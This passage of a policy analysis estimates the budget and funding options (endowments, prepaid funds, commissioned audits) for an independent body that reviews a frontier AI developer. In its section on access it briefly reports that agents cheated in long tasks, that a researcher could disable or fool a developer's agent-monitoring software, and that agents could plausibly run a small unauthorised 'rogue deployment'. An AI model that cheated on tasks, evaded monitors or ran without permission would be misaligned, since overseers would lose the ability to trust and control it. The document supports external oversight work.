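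For a small body, the length of each review affects annual cost more than the number of reviews or the level of pay. Compared with the low case, longer reviews add $4.6 million a year, doubling the number of reviews adds $3.4 million, including computing, and raising technical staff pay to $600,000 adds $2.2 million. Together, the three changes add much more, because the body then employs five times as many technical staff and pays each of them 71% more.

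Computing accounts for less of the cost than one might expect, because people still have to interpret the results. IFP notes that evaluators may need to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty. METR found that agents had cheated in some long-task runs that at first looked successful. Even if the developer supplied all the computing for free, the high case would cost more than $37 million. AI tools may reduce the reading, but reviewers would then have to check the tools.

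The high case is probably near the top of the plausible range, since it would give the reviewer of a single developer a budget about half the size of the UK institute's for 2025/26. If technical staff cost $350,000 each, as IFP assumes, the high case would come to $32.6 million. A budget of about $30 million therefore seems reasonable for a thorough reviewer, and it happens to match the yearly minimum that Meta promised its board in 2024. The low case costs about two thirds of METR's reported 2025 budget and would pay for a useful but limited check.

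Reviewing the company at regular intervals, instead of each model as it comes out, would make the workload easier to predict. With two large reviews a year, the developer's release schedule would have little effect on the body's costs. METR also argues in its *Progress Report* (2026) that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for judging the risks of misaligned AI than assessments of single models at their public release.

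### Paying for it permanently

To cover $30 million a year, an endowment would need $750 million if the trustees spent 4% of the capital each year, or $600 million if they spent 5%.

| Yearly budget | Six-year prepaid fund, ignoring returns | Endowment at 5% | Endowment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million (low case) | $32 million | $108 million | $135 million |
| $30 million | $180 million | $600 million | $750 million |
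| $43.6 million (high case) | $261 million | $871 million | $1.09 billion |

If the prepaid fund earned 4% a year above the growth of the body's costs, $164 million would cover six years at $30 million a year. The endowment, with a 4% annual payout, would need more than four times as much cash at the start.

The lower payout rate is the safer choice. If the trustees spent $30 million a year from a $600 million endowment that earned only 4% above the growth of costs, the money would run out after about 41 years, though that is far longer than any prepaid fund under discussion would last.

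Rising costs are a more immediate danger. IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI is already more than five times what CAISI has now. If the cost of reviewing a developer grew two percentage points a year faster than the trustees expected, the safe payout would fall from 4% to 2%, and the $30 million budget would need a $1.5 billion endowment. If costs grew as fast as the investments, no endowment would be large enough.

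Large developers can afford these sums. OpenAI and Anthropic will offer up to £200 million (about $267 million) in model credits to a new British biosecurity initiative, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). That is more than the six-year fund for the high case. Credits cost developers less than their face value because developers are giving away model use instead of cash, but the offer shows that they can fund safety work on this scale. Even the $750 million endowment would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.

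Smaller developers would find it harder to fund a reviewer. For a company that spends $10 billion a year, a reviewer with a yearly budget of $30 million would take 0.3% of annual spending. A six-year fund would take 1.8% of one year's spending, and an endowment would take 7.5%. For a company that spends $1 billion a year, the yearly budget would take 3% and the endowment 75%. Such a company would do better to share a reviewer with other developers or start with a budget close to the low case.

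A developer could also endow only part of the body. In the high case, the secretariat and members cost about $5.2 million a year with overhead, so an endowment of about $129 million would pay for them at 4%. A prepaid fund, guarantee or levy could then cover the testing. The developer could still cut the testing by declining to pay again, but this would not close the body. The members would keep their pay and a small staff, and could tell the public that they could no longer fund tests of the developer's models.

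### Whether money is wasted without access

Critics could reasonably say that much of a $30 million budget would be wasted if the developer withheld its unreleased models and internal documents.

Some of METR's most revealing work took little staff time. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software the company uses to monitor its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. At IFP's rate, that time costs about $23,000. The researcher found several new weaknesses and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. No outside team could have done the same test without Anthropic's permission, whatever its budget.

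METR's first Frontier Risk Report also depended on unusual access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it private information, including how the companies used them. METR combined this with six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and records of past incidents. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR says the access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

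Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model, and often only days. Some developers restrict how quickly evaluators can use the model, or change it during testing. Faults in the connection to the model may appear only after hours of testing.

A short testing period limits what a reviewer can do with its money. If the body in the high case had access to a model for only two weeks, its 40 technical staff could do 80 staff-weeks of work, about half of the planned 150, even if they worked on nothing else. To finish in time, the body would need 75 people, most of whom would have nothing to review for much of the year. The developer would achieve more by giving the original team another two weeks than by paying for 35 extra employees.

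Access without enough staff also achieves little, because someone has to run the model, read the documents and interview employees. The low case has eight technical staff, so a developer could give them every document they asked for and still be confident that most would go unread.

A company also should not withhold the budget until it has granted access, because it could then keep the reviewer small by delaying access and later cite the reviewer's size as a reason not to trust it with more. It would be better to secure the full amount at the start and let the body decide how quickly to spend it. With $180 million in a trust, the body could begin near the low case, build tests on public models, and hire more people as access improved. Unspent money would stay in the trust and make the fund last longer.

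### Commissioning work from others

A small body could hire specialists and use its own staff to choose the questions and judge the answers. This would avoid the costly double-checking that Schuett and colleagues warned of. Brundage and colleagues expect many audits to work this way for now, because one organisation rarely has all the necessary skills. SecureBio assesses biological risks, for example, while Transluce specialises in tests that look inside a model. A lead auditor would coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit.

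Commissioning audits looks cheaper for a body that wants a few thorough reviews. If each of the three annual reviews in the low case took 150 staff-weeks, the body would need 20 technical staff and cost about $10 million a year. If it instead bought three moderate audits at $1 million each and kept three technical staff to supervise them, it would cost about $5.9 million a year, assuming the fees covered computing. The savings would come mainly from audit firms building a test once and using it on several developers' models.

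The comparison depends heavily on the audit price, which Brundage and colleagues give as $1 million or more. At about $2.4 million per audit, the saving would disappear. The body that commissions its audits would also have only three technical staff to investigate an incident between reviews, compared with 20 if it did the work itself.

The body could check its auditors by repeating only part of their work. In Gujarat, independent engineers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. If a second team repeated a fifth of each commissioned audit at a proportional cost, the body would pay another $600,000 a year, for a total of about $6.5 million, which is still well below the cost of doing all the reviews itself.

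The body might also hope to use government test results for free. The UK institute publishes a fair amount about its methods and findings, but Brundage and colleagues say public reporting by governments is uncommon and limited. Governments can also stop publishing. In June 2026, US Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If it did stop, a body that relied on those findings would need money to commission its own tests at short notice.

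Commissioned auditors can also become dependent on a large customer. In other industries, rules on auditor independence often treat a client as a concern when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Three audits at $1 million each would provide about 21% of an organisation's income if it earned $14 million a year. This dependence would do less harm because the customer would be the oversight body, not the developer. The body could still reduce it by using several firms, which would also make it easier to replace one that did poor work.

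Some of the best evaluators might refuse the work. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, also turns down donations from employees of frontier developers and donations made at their direction. It might object to fees from a trust funded by a developer, even if the developer had no say in how the trustees spent the money. A body that plans to rely on outside evaluators should find out whether they would accept its money before deciding how many technical staff to hire.
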